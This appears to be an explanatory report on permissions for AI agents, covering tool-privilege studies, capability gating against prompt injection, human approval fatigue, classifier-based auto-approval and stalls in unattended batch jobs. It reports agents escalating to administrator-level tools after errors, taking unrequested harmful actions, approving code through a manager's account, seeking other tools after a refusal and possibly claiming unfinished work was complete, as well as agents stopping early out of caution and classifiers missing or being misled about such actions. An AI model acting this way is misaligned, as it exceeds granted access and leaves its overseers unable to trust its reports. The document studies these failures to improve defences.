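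Training aimed at tool choice worked better. Yang and colleagues gave models worked examples of choosing modest tools, then rewarded them for persisting with those tools after an error. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The three small models they trained kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool selection. Those tests measure general ability, however, so a model could keep its scores while finishing fewer of the scenarios.

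### Labels, instructions and retries

An agent might also choose better if it knew how powerful each tool was. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on the same 544 scenarios in October 2026. Some runs added a label to each tool description, giving a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Other runs gave the agent a written instruction to use minimum permissions and to retry at the same level after a failure.

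They also found that the original measure doesn't count a broad tool if the agent calls it after trying each modest tool once, even though every modest tool in the benchmark works on the second call. Kimi K2.5 overused its permissions in 18.0% of scenarios by that measure, and in 87.3% when broad tools called at any point were counted.

Separating early from later use of broad tools changes what the labels appear to achieve. On Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut early use by 19.3 percentage points, but later use rose by 15.1 points. In a task to publish an article, the unlabeled agent tried one modest tool, hit an error and switched to a broad one. With labels, it tried all three modest tools before switching. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first modest tool, and the retry worked.

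The table compares three models, with all figures as percentages of scenarios.

| Model | Guidance | Used a broad tool | Finished | Finished without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | None | 77.2 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Instruction | 53.5 | 93.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Instruction and labels | 39.3 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 16.0 | 66.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Instruction | 4.8 | 73.7 | 68.9 |
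| GPT-5.2 | Instruction and labels | 2.4 | 68.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 7.9 | 19.9 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Instruction | 2.0 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Instruction and labels | 3.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low completion figures mostly because it acted cautiously. In most scenarios it tried each modest tool once, received three errors, then stopped and reported the failure. A user who was present could tell it to try again, but in an unattended job the item would stay unfinished. Real tools seldom all fail on the first call, however.

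The labels hurt one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which finished 45.2% of scenarios with them instead of 82.0%, largely because it started calling tools that didn't exist. Yang and colleagues measured an overuse rate of 55.9% for this model, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% on the same scenarios. The two teams ordered the tools and served the model differently, so the exact percentages don't reliably predict how an agent will behave in another setup.

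Cost labels can help even when some are wrong. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random values, most of the benefit remained on the two models they tried. Labels of similar length that gave a tool's response time instead brought no improvement on any model. However, the labels have to come from a source that an attacker can't edit, because they reach the model as text, like everything else it reads.

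Where misuse would be serious, the results favor taking a tool away from an agent over telling the agent to avoid it. Even with the best guidance, GPT-5.2 used a broad tool in 2.4% of scenarios, which would be 240 cases in a run of 10,000 under the same conditions. If the host program removed the broad tools and enforced the removal, the number would be zero. Neither study tested this, so it is not known how many tasks the agents would then have finished. An agent that had relied on a broad tool might retry a modest one and succeed, or it might give up.

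Part of the remedy may lie outside the permission system. Parkinson and colleagues tested the two smaller Qwen models both with and without errors. The models used a broad tool in 70.4% and 87.7% of scenarios when the first calls failed, but in only 8.1% and 6.1% when there were no errors. Ordinary software that retried temporary errors before passing them to the model would probably prevent many of these escalations.

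### Hiding a risky tool until a step needs it

With a fixed list, an agent has the same tools throughout a task. The insurer's agent can call `pay_claim` while it is still reading the customer's letter, which is when an injected instruction would arrive. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes a gate that reveals a risky tool only when the next step requires it and a trusted source has authorized it.

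The gate needs a description of each tool, covering the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorization it needs. At every step, software searches for the cheapest route to the goal:

score = Σ cost + λ · Σ risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the risk total, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator sets λ, which determines how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risky tool. If each step counts as 1, a route with one high-risk tool and a safe route five steps longer score equally when λ is 1.25. Above that value, the software selects the safe route.

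After choosing a route, the software shows the agent only the tools for its next step and hides any medium- or high-risk tool that hasn't been authorized. For the insurer, `pay_claim` might require a fact called `cover_confirmed`, which only the policy system could set. The tool would stay hidden until that system confirmed the customer's cover.

The experiment used 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. The agent was a script that carried out any injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible to it.

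| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks finished | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 100% |
| The 10 that best matched the request by keyword | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool it could currently run | 100% | 75% |
| Tools needed for the next step | 100% | 25% |
| The same with the gate, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0% |
| The same with the gate, λ = 2 | 100% | 0% |

In the row for λ = 0.5, the route search selected a risky shortcut. The gate withheld it for lack of authorization, so half of the tasks that needed an authorized action failed. With λ at 2, the search selected the longer, authorized route and every task finished.

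Seven hosted language models then replaced the script on 80 of the tasks. For every model, turning the gate on cut the share of attacks that led to a high-risk call from 25% to zero, and every task that needed an authorized action still finished. The identical figures are less surprising given the setup. Where the hosting service allowed it, the model had to pick a tool from a very short list at each step, so a model inclined to refuse had little chance to.

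The protection depends on who can set the authorization facts. If a letter could set `cover_confirmed`, an attacker could open the gate by writing one, and the same experiment confirms that the defense then fails. Some of the benchmark's conditions are also lenient. For example, reading an email is enough to mark its deletion as approved, which few hospitals or banks would accept.

The comparison leaves out a fixed list that a person has written for a particular job. For a job that only summarizes emails, such a list would omit `send_email` and protect as well as the gate does. The gate protects better when a job needs a risky tool at one stage and reads untrusted material at another. A claims run does both, but its operator could get part of the gate's benefit by using two agents, one that reads letters and another that makes payments.

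### Who writes the list

The developer of an ordinary phone app declares its permissions, and reviewers can inspect the code to see why the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that neither method works for an agent with open-ended tasks. No developer has decided the agent's purpose in advance, and the agent effectively writes a new program for each request, so there is no fixed code to inspect. A policy could instead be predicted from the request, but it becomes hard to update safely once the agent has read untrusted text. Clearing the agent's memory before each new prediction is secure, but it discards work the agent may need.

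The published error rates for the three approaches measure different things.

In Ji and colleagues' SEAgent system, administrators label agents, tools and databases with security attributes and specify which paths between them to allow, block or refer to the user. Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their tests succeeded and that agents finished as many tasks as unprotected ones, with few false alarms in most scenarios. Shi and colleagues also reduced successful attacks on the ASB benchmark to zero with handwritten rules. In both cases, security researchers working on known benchmarks wrote the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* calls manual policy writing error-prone, and the tests don't show how often a hospital's or insurer's own staff would forget to grant a permission.

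The best evidence on policies inferred from the user's request comes from Progent, whose first-draft policies let 2.5% of attacks succeed. The rate was higher when weaker models wrote the policies, but still under 5% with updates switched on. AuthBench, another benchmark that Parkinson and colleagues describe, asks models to produce a least-privilege permission set directly, so it tests how well they write the list, separately from enforcement. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) notes that in coding tasks, a single policy for the whole task can't give two agents different permissions, even if one only needs to read files that the other edits.

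An agent's limits can also come from code when part of its behavior is written in advance. *SkillScope* (2026) analyzes agent skills, which package instructions and scripts for particular tasks, by graphing the actions each skill can take and comparing them with the user's task. It identified skills with excessive permissions with an F1 score of 94.53%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, almost 10%, had more permissions than they needed. Restricting these skills cut unnecessary actions by 88.56%, and the paper reports that legitimate tasks still finished.

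A scheduled claims job is more like the phone app than the open-ended assistant. A team owns it and can check past runs to see which tools it has called. A list written by that team is therefore more practical than these studies might suggest, and there is less reason to have a model rewrite the list for every claim.

### Measuring the cost of a restriction

Restricting an agent's tools can cause false refusals, interrupt users and slow the agent down. Counts of blocked attacks and finished tasks don't measure these effects.

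Ji and colleagues come closest to measuring these drawbacks. Besides attacks and finished tasks, they report false alarms and running time, which they found to be about the same with SEAgent as without it. They also report that IsolateGPT, an older system that keeps applications separate and asks users to confirm risky steps, lost up to 34% of task success and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases on tasks with several tools. Those figures come from the developers of a competing system, but they show how much legitimate work a restriction can prevent.

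*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* measures false refusals with the over-block rate, the share of tasks needing authorization that fail because the system never showed the agent a tool it legitimately needed. The rate was 50% with λ at 0.5 and zero with λ at 2. The gate also increased the amount of text the models processed by about 17%, mostly because the agent took extra steps to obtain authorization. Shi and colleagues roughly measure user burden by counting the policy updates that need approval, but the count doesn't measure how long the agent waits for an answer.

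Parkinson and colleagues' measure is also worth adopting. They count the tasks an agent finishes without using a broad tool. If they counted only broad-tool calls, an agent that does nothing would score well, and if they counted only finished tasks, an agent could score well by using administrator access for everything.

None of these experiments tests agents on a regulated batch job. AgentDojo includes banking, and Yang and colleagues include healthcare and government, but the agents work on separate, simulated tasks. Research on coding agents has a similar gap. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that nobody has tested runtime policy checks in software repositories, where documentation often contains genuine commands that look much like injected ones.

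A false-refusal rate from separate tasks can mislead the operator of a batch job. A policy that wrongly blocks 1% of a benchmark's varied tasks won't necessarily block 100 claims in a run of 10,000 similar ones. It would affect all 10,000 if every claim needs a letter and the list has no grant for `send_letter`, and perhaps none if the list is complete. The operator would learn more by trying the actual list on a sample of past claims, including unusual ones, and recording which calls it blocked, how many claims finished and how long any approvals took.

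## What does it cost when a person is there to approve?

When the insurer's agent calls `send_letter` and no rule covers it, a claims handler at the screen has to resolve the refusal. She first has to find out which tool is missing, which can be slow if the agent reports only that it couldn't write to the customer. She then leaves her own work to decide whether the agent should have the tool, for which claims and for how long, or to find a colleague with the authority to decide. Finally, someone has to record the grant, or the same call will be refused again tomorrow.

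Most interactive products shorten this by turning the unmatched call into a prompt that shows the handler the proposed call and lets them click to approve or reject it. OpenAI (2026) describes how its staff use Codex, its coding agent. A user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Administrators add narrow standing rules for everyday commands, such as one that lets Codex view and list proposed code changes on GitHub. Users cannot override the administrators' requirements.

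### Lost time and lost attention

A single approval takes little time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The 34 who had to approve every action spent about 8 seconds on each decision, or 142 seconds for all 18.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 coding-agent actions at OpenAI. The agent would have stopped to ask a person about 720 of them. At 8 seconds each, answering those prompts would take about an hour and a half. That is a low estimate, because Yan's participants had no other work to return to after each interruption.

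Attention is harder to measure. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the people who had to approve each action still let 40% of these through. Some of that was probably preference rather than inattention. Thirty of the 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. But 12 also let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require.

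Professional developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command or reading a secret file, without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said this, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Most respondents said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The sample was not representative and the answers are self-reports, so the percentages are rough.

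### What people approve, and what they miss

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 calls are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The company suspects that users approve out of habit, partly because they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That contrast is some evidence of habit, but people can also reject a plan because they want the work done differently.

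Anthropic directly tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

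The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier, a language model that decides whether a call may run, blocked 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% for commands planted early in a session to about 5% for those planted after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat. The rest of this table follows from Anthropic's count of the cases where the two disagreed.

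| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to explain why that product was becoming the default. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a real project, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between testers and doesn't show how anyone's attention changed over time. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless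 commands either side refused.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the classifier-supervised ones. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who picks which mode and for what work.

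Approval prompts often contain too little information for the reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A handler asked to approve `pay_claim` for $1,200 can judge the request more easily because the call includes the amount.

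### How friction wears away the list

A user who tires of approval prompts can write a rule that stops them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for the shell, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. Those rules are nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or open network connections itself. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.

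Other users skip the list. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that launches another copy of Codex with its protections off. Both companies publish these findings to support replacing prompts, but the findings are counts of settings, which leave less room for interpretation than the tester study.

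Choosing "always allow" is understandable, because one click removes every later prompt of the same kind and the harm it permits is unlikely on any given day. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 analysis of how people supervise agents, these options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts. Once enough of these rules accumulate, a deny-by-default list blocks very few calls.

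Tired approvers can also hand the approving to an agent, which makes the approval record less reliable. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines a London financial-technology startup preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which outside auditors examine a company's security controls. The company required every code change to be approved from an account other than the author's. From October 3, all 263 changes merged into the main branch by accounts other than automated bots met that rule, but 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which were which. The case concerns code review at one small company, but a tool grant recorded under a manager's name has the same weakness if an agent can use the manager's login.

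### A model in the approver's place

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that can answer approval prompts in place of a person. Anthropic's auto mode has been the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan since release 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the current project without a check. The user's allow-rules still apply, except any that the program recognizes as broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Most other calls, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad call. It also removes the results of earlier calls, because injected instructions usually arrive there. A quick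 first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

Anthropic published error rates for this design in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also cleared some dangerous calls, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged consent. For example, it identified overwriting a shared code history as dangerous but treated "clean up the PR" as permission to do it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on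 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate.

OpenAI's Auto-review has a smaller role, judging only Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, a restricted area with set limits on files and network access. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In tests on invented cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled it into approving commands.

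Both systems share a difficulty with the human reviewer, since a command's text may not reveal what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, and one version of that file makes it delete the source code. They ran auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier, on 102 tasks that hid a destructive step inside an innocent-looking tool, and 62.7% ended in harm. When they replaced the classifier with their own system, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and shows a reviewing model the effects, the figure fell to 6.9%. That approach suits file changes, which the system can discard, but not real bank payments, which it can't try out first.

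### Comparing the guarantees

Unlike a fixed list, which refuses every unmatched call, a reviewing model only makes refusal likely. At the March miss rate, about 17 of every 100 overeager actions an agent tried would get past the classifier. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says the feature "is not a deterministic security guarantee."

The insurer's rules allow any domestic payment up to $500, so they would let through a $320 payment on a claim the handler had only asked the agent to summarize. But a reviewer model that reads the handler's request could detect that she never asked for a payment.

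How much protection the system loses depends on where the operator puts the model. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because only the approver changes and the sandbox keeps its limits. In auto mode, by contrast, the classifier can allow a call that no rule covers, so the system no longer denies by default. The insurer could do as OpenAI does and let a model review the payments over $500 that rule 4 holds, while the system still refuses `send_letter` and payments abroad. The model could then approve a wrong payment, but only of a kind that a person had already decided to permit on review.

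Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack current Claude models in auto mode through prompt injection, and none succeeded. But auto mode had little protection to add, because the models themselves resisted nearly all such attacks. Anthropic reports that attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks bypassed.

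### The dispute over constant review

Officials disagreed about human approval at a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet covering government technology. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said a person "has always to be in the loop" and that his agency was taking that approach. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep someone involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He favored letting agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

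Phogat's position is strongest where a mistake is irreversible or someone must answer for it legally. A model can't take that responsibility, and a careful person may know things about a case that aren't in any transcript. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

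Rojas doubts that careful review lasts, and the evidence on frequent prompts favors him. Requiring a person to approve every call doesn't ensure that they read each one. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven action types without close review more often than other developers did. Mandatory approval may still produce a signature for each call, which an agency could mistake for oversight.

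Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that using a model is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if someone misled the agent. This is close to Rojas's restricted privileges, and it makes the allow-list more important as human approval becomes rarer.

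### Fewer, larger decisions

If people's attention runs out after dozens of prompts, an operator can ask them to make fewer, more important decisions. A person might approve a plan once, or the whole set of tools a job will use, and let the calls within it run. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with decisions of this size. But nobody in these studies planted a dangerous step in a plan, so we don't know how many such steps people would catch.

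Yan's experiment is a warning against assuming that fewer prompts are enough. One group of participants saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven that went beyond the task. They approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the people who had judged all 18 actions. Another group wrote standing rules in advance for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never". They did worse, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions against 60% for people who approved every action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. (Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.)

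Part of the trouble was that the categories were too broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the task required and a $25 lounge pass nobody had requested, so neither "allow" nor "never" fit. A narrower grant can name the tool and limit its arguments. A larger decision is worth the approver's attention only if the approval covers the individual tool calls that follow from it and the host program prevents the agent from exceeding it.

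The insurer's manager could review one page before a claims run. It would list `get_claim`, `get_policy`, `send_letter` and `pay_claim`, with the $500 limit, the ban on foreign accounts and an expiry date for the grants. The system would turn her approval into grants, and a handler would see only payments above the limit. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted a similar check before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. If payments above the limit are rare, the handler has time to open each claim and compare the repair invoice with the amount before she approves it.

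## Why do batch jobs stall under an allow-list, and is it a deadlock?

Suppose a hospital receives 2,000 referral letters a day from family doctors and has an agent process them overnight. The agent reads each letter, finds the patient's record, adds the patient to a clinic's waiting list and sends a confirmation. The hospital has granted it a tool for each step. But one letter in 1,000 mentions a scan held at another hospital. The agent needs `get_outside_scan` to fetch the scan, and nobody thought to grant that tool.

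If the job waits for a person at the first such call, it finishes unaided only on nights when no letter needs the tool. Assuming the letters are independent of one another, the probability of such a night is:

0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135

The job therefore finishes on about one night in seven, even though its allow-list covers 99.9% of the letters. When it stalls, it has processed 686 letters on average, and about 1,300 more are waiting behind the one that needs a scan. Almost all of those need only tools the hospital has already granted.

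Halving the rate of exceptions raises the chance of finishing only to 37%. To finish on 95% of nights, the hospital would need a list that failed on no more than about one letter in 39,000. A trial of only 2,000 past letters can't confirm that, because even the current list would pass it 13.5% of the time. Exceptions that arrive together disrupt fewer nights. If the same average of two a night came as 20 letters on every tenth night, the job would finish on the other nine.

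A strict allow-list refuses an unmatched call immediately, so the stall comes from an ask rule or from a product that turns unmatched calls into approval prompts. When nobody is present to answer a prompt, the host program can wait, refuse the call or allow it.

The developers of opencode, an open-source coding agent, have had to choose among these options for `opencode run`, the command that runs the agent without its usual interface. By February 2026, users had reported runs that hung on a question and runs that failed because the program rejected every request for permission. Contributors proposed fixes that would either approve or deny requests automatically.

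### What counts as a deadlock

A job stalls when it stops making progress, whatever the cause. A deadlock, in the usual technical sense, is a stall in which each party waits for something that only another waiting party can release. People often use the word more loosely for any frozen job.

In *System Deadlocks* (1971), a survey of the problem in early operating systems, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani give four conditions that must all hold:

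1. **Mutual exclusion:** a task has sole control of the resources it uses.
2. **Wait for:** a task keeps the resources it has while it waits for more.
3. **No preemption:** nothing can take a resource from a task until the task has finished with it.
4. **Circular wait:** the tasks form a closed chain, in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

Their everyday example is a square of one-way streets with a car blocking each corner. Each car needs the space the next one occupies, so none can move. There is already enough road for each car, so adding more elsewhere in the town wouldn't help.

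The survey defines resources to include files, programs and machines. In a factory, they can also include people and the information a task needs. An approver's decision can therefore count as a resource that the agent's job is waiting for.

### Four stalls, tested against the conditions

Late in the evening, the agent reaches a letter that mentions an outside scan. The system holds the tool call and sends a prompt to a clerk who has gone home. The job may have sole control of a patient's record and keep it while waiting, with no way for anything else to take it away, so three of the conditions for deadlock can hold. But the clerk needs nothing from the job, so there is no circular wait. The job continues if she answers at 8 a.m., but it waits forever if the prompt went to a window that nobody will open.

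*Getting Sub-agents to work in workspaces*, an issue on the tracker of the code-hosting platform OneDev, describes this kind of stall in opencode. The main agent can start sub-agents, which run in their own sessions. In unattended runs, the sub-agents can hang at a permission prompt, even when the operator has told the main process to skip permissions. Software that detects deadlocks by looking for a closed chain of waiting processes would not detect this stall.

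A job can also stall before it has any grants. The hospital's security officer wants to see which tools the job needs before she approves them, but the team can find out only by running it. If the job stops at each refusal, the team learns of one missing tool a night. A job that needs six tools would be refused on six nights and finish on the seventh, unless a rare letter needed another tool.

This is a circular dependency in the approval process, but it does not meet the four conditions for deadlock. Neither side has exclusive control of a resource that the other needs. The officer could also get the information elsewhere, for instance from the records of staff who did the work before, so she isn't waiting for something only the job can release.

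Now suppose the agent locks a patient's record while updating it, so that nobody else can open it. Partway through, it asks for the outside scan. The clerk is on duty this time, but she has to read the record to decide whether the request is proper. The job keeps the record locked while it waits for her decision, which she can't make until the record is unlocked. If the system never breaks a lock, all four conditions hold and this is a true deadlock. A second clerk wouldn't help, because she couldn't open the record either. The clerk could approve the request without reading the record, which would free the job but defeat the purpose of asking her.

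The approval software can get stuck too. The hospital's server has four worker slots, each running one job at a time. A job keeps its slot while it waits for approval, and the approval process, which delivers prompts and records decisions, also needs a slot. If four letter jobs are waiting, the approval process can't start, so none of the four can finish.

With interchangeable resources such as slots, a closed chain of requests is necessary but not sufficient for a deadlock. Coffman and colleagues check for one by finding a task whose requests the free resources can satisfy, assuming that it finishes and returns everything it holds, and repeating until no such task remains. Any tasks left at the end are deadlocked. If one of the hospital's four slots is running an ordinary report, the report finishes, the approval process takes its slot and the letter jobs get their answers. If letter jobs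 fill all four slots, no task can finish. A test with one job would therefore pass, and the fault would appear only on a busy night.

| Stall | Exclusive control | Holds while waiting | No preemption | Circular wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there to answer | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No | Endless wait |
| The approver wants the tool list before the job can run | No | No | No | Only in the procedure | Circular dependency |
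| The job locks the record the approver must open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deadlock |
| Waiting jobs fill the slots the approval process needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deadlock |

The distinction matters when fixing the job. Putting a clerk on the night shift resolves the endless wait but neither deadlock. Restarting the job releases the record or the slots, but the job can get stuck again if it sends the same question in the same way.

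### When the system refuses and the job carries on

An operator can avoid this waiting by having the system refuse any call that would need a person. Hedi_Ghediri, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, asked for this in a post on the company's forum, *Disable permissions ask in sandbox*. He says the sandbox already sets the limits he wants, so he would rather have a command fail and let the agent react than have a prompt interrupt the work. According to the reply, Cursor's unattended mode already does this. Unless the user overrides it, the program silently denies any command that isn't on the allow-list, and the agent sees the failure.

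A programmer who looks at the result an hour later will probably notice what is missing. In the hospital, the model that receives the refusal at 2 a.m. might put the patient on the waiting list without the scan, then write in its summary that it processed all 2,000 letters. If the scheduler checks only that the program ended normally, it records a success.

Such a failure is easy to miss. On average, two letters a night would go wrong, so a sample of 50 letters would have about a 95% chance of containing neither. Over a year, about 730 letters would be affected, and the only trace of each may be a line in a log.

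One user of `opencode run` reported that the agent started, perhaps listed the files in a folder, and ended without writing anything, even though the configuration allowed every tool. Another found that the command printed nothing while it worked, so a run of several minutes looked the same as a hung one.

A refused agent may also keep trying. It can repeat the call, change an argument and call again, or look for another tool that gets the same result. Software that automatically retries failed calls makes this worse if it treats a refusal like a dropped connection, which may recover in a minute. The refusals continue until a person adds the missing grant. A job that retries every 30 seconds from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. is refused 960 times.

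This is a stall, because the job makes no progress, but it isn't a deadlock, because the job isn't waiting for anyone. It can be harder to spot than a frozen job, because the process is still running, the model is still producing text and the bill is still rising. A monitor that checks only for activity will report no problem. Retries can also create a security problem. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents that met temporary errors often switched to tools with broader permissions. An agent refused `get_outside_scan` might likewise try to get the scan through a general web or email tool.

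### When no answer counts as a yes

The third possibility is that the call goes through because nobody is there to object. ConnectOnion's *No Dialog Is Not Approval* (August 2026) describes a case of this in the company's own agent software. Its developers started an unattended run in Auto mode, which lets the agent do routine work without prompts, and asked the agent to write a harmless test file outside its project folder. The agent wrote the file without asking anyone. In the company's chat interface, the same request in the same mode was refused.

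The cause was an old shortcut in the code. The Auto rules could allow a call, deny it or ask the user, and asking meant opening a dialog. The program therefore applied the rules only when it could show one. With no interface attached, it skipped them and ran the call. It also skipped the deny rules and the file path checks, which were part of the same step. An operator who had tested the rules in the chat window would have had no reason to expect a different result at night.

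ConnectOnion considered denying every call in unattended runs but decided that this would make Auto mode useless, since its purpose is to let the agent read and edit project files on its own. The program now applies the same rules with or without an interface, so allowed calls run and denied calls fail, but "ask" becomes a denial when nobody can answer. An operator who wants broader access for an unattended run has to select it explicitly.

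This is one company's account of a test file, and it reports no damage. But the mistake is easy to make wherever a permission check shares code with the window that displays it. The corrected behavior also means that the hospital's system goes back to refusing requests silently. The letter that needs an outside scan no longer stops the job or bypasses the rules, but someone still has to find out that it isn't finished.

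### Whether anyone could finish the job

A missing tool is one reason a job can stall. Regulated work also has rules about who may do which steps, and these can make a job impossible even when someone is authorized to do each step.

In *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (1999), Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri give the example of a tax refund. A clerk prepares a check, and two different managers each decide whether to approve it. A third manager collects their decisions, and a second clerk issues or cancels the check. Dividing the work makes fraud harder, because several people would have to collude. But an office with only two managers can never finish a refund, however many clerks it has. The paper's system therefore plans who could do each task before the work begins, and revises the plan if something goes wrong.

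Wang and Li's *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (2007) studies the general question of whether any assignment of authorized users to steps can complete a workflow without breaking a rule. This is called the workflow satisfiability problem. They published a journal version, *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Authorization Systems*, in 2010.

The hospital could run into this problem after it grants the scan tool if it sets up three steps and requires a different party for each.

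| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Request the outside scan | The agent |
| Approve the request | Ana or Ben |
| Confirm that the scan belongs to the right patient | Ana or Ben |

During the day, Ana can approve and Ben can confirm, or the other way round. At night only Ana is on duty. She is authorized for each step, so checking the steps separately would reveal no problem, but the rule stops her from doing both. The agent requests the scan, Ana approves it, and the job halts with one step left.

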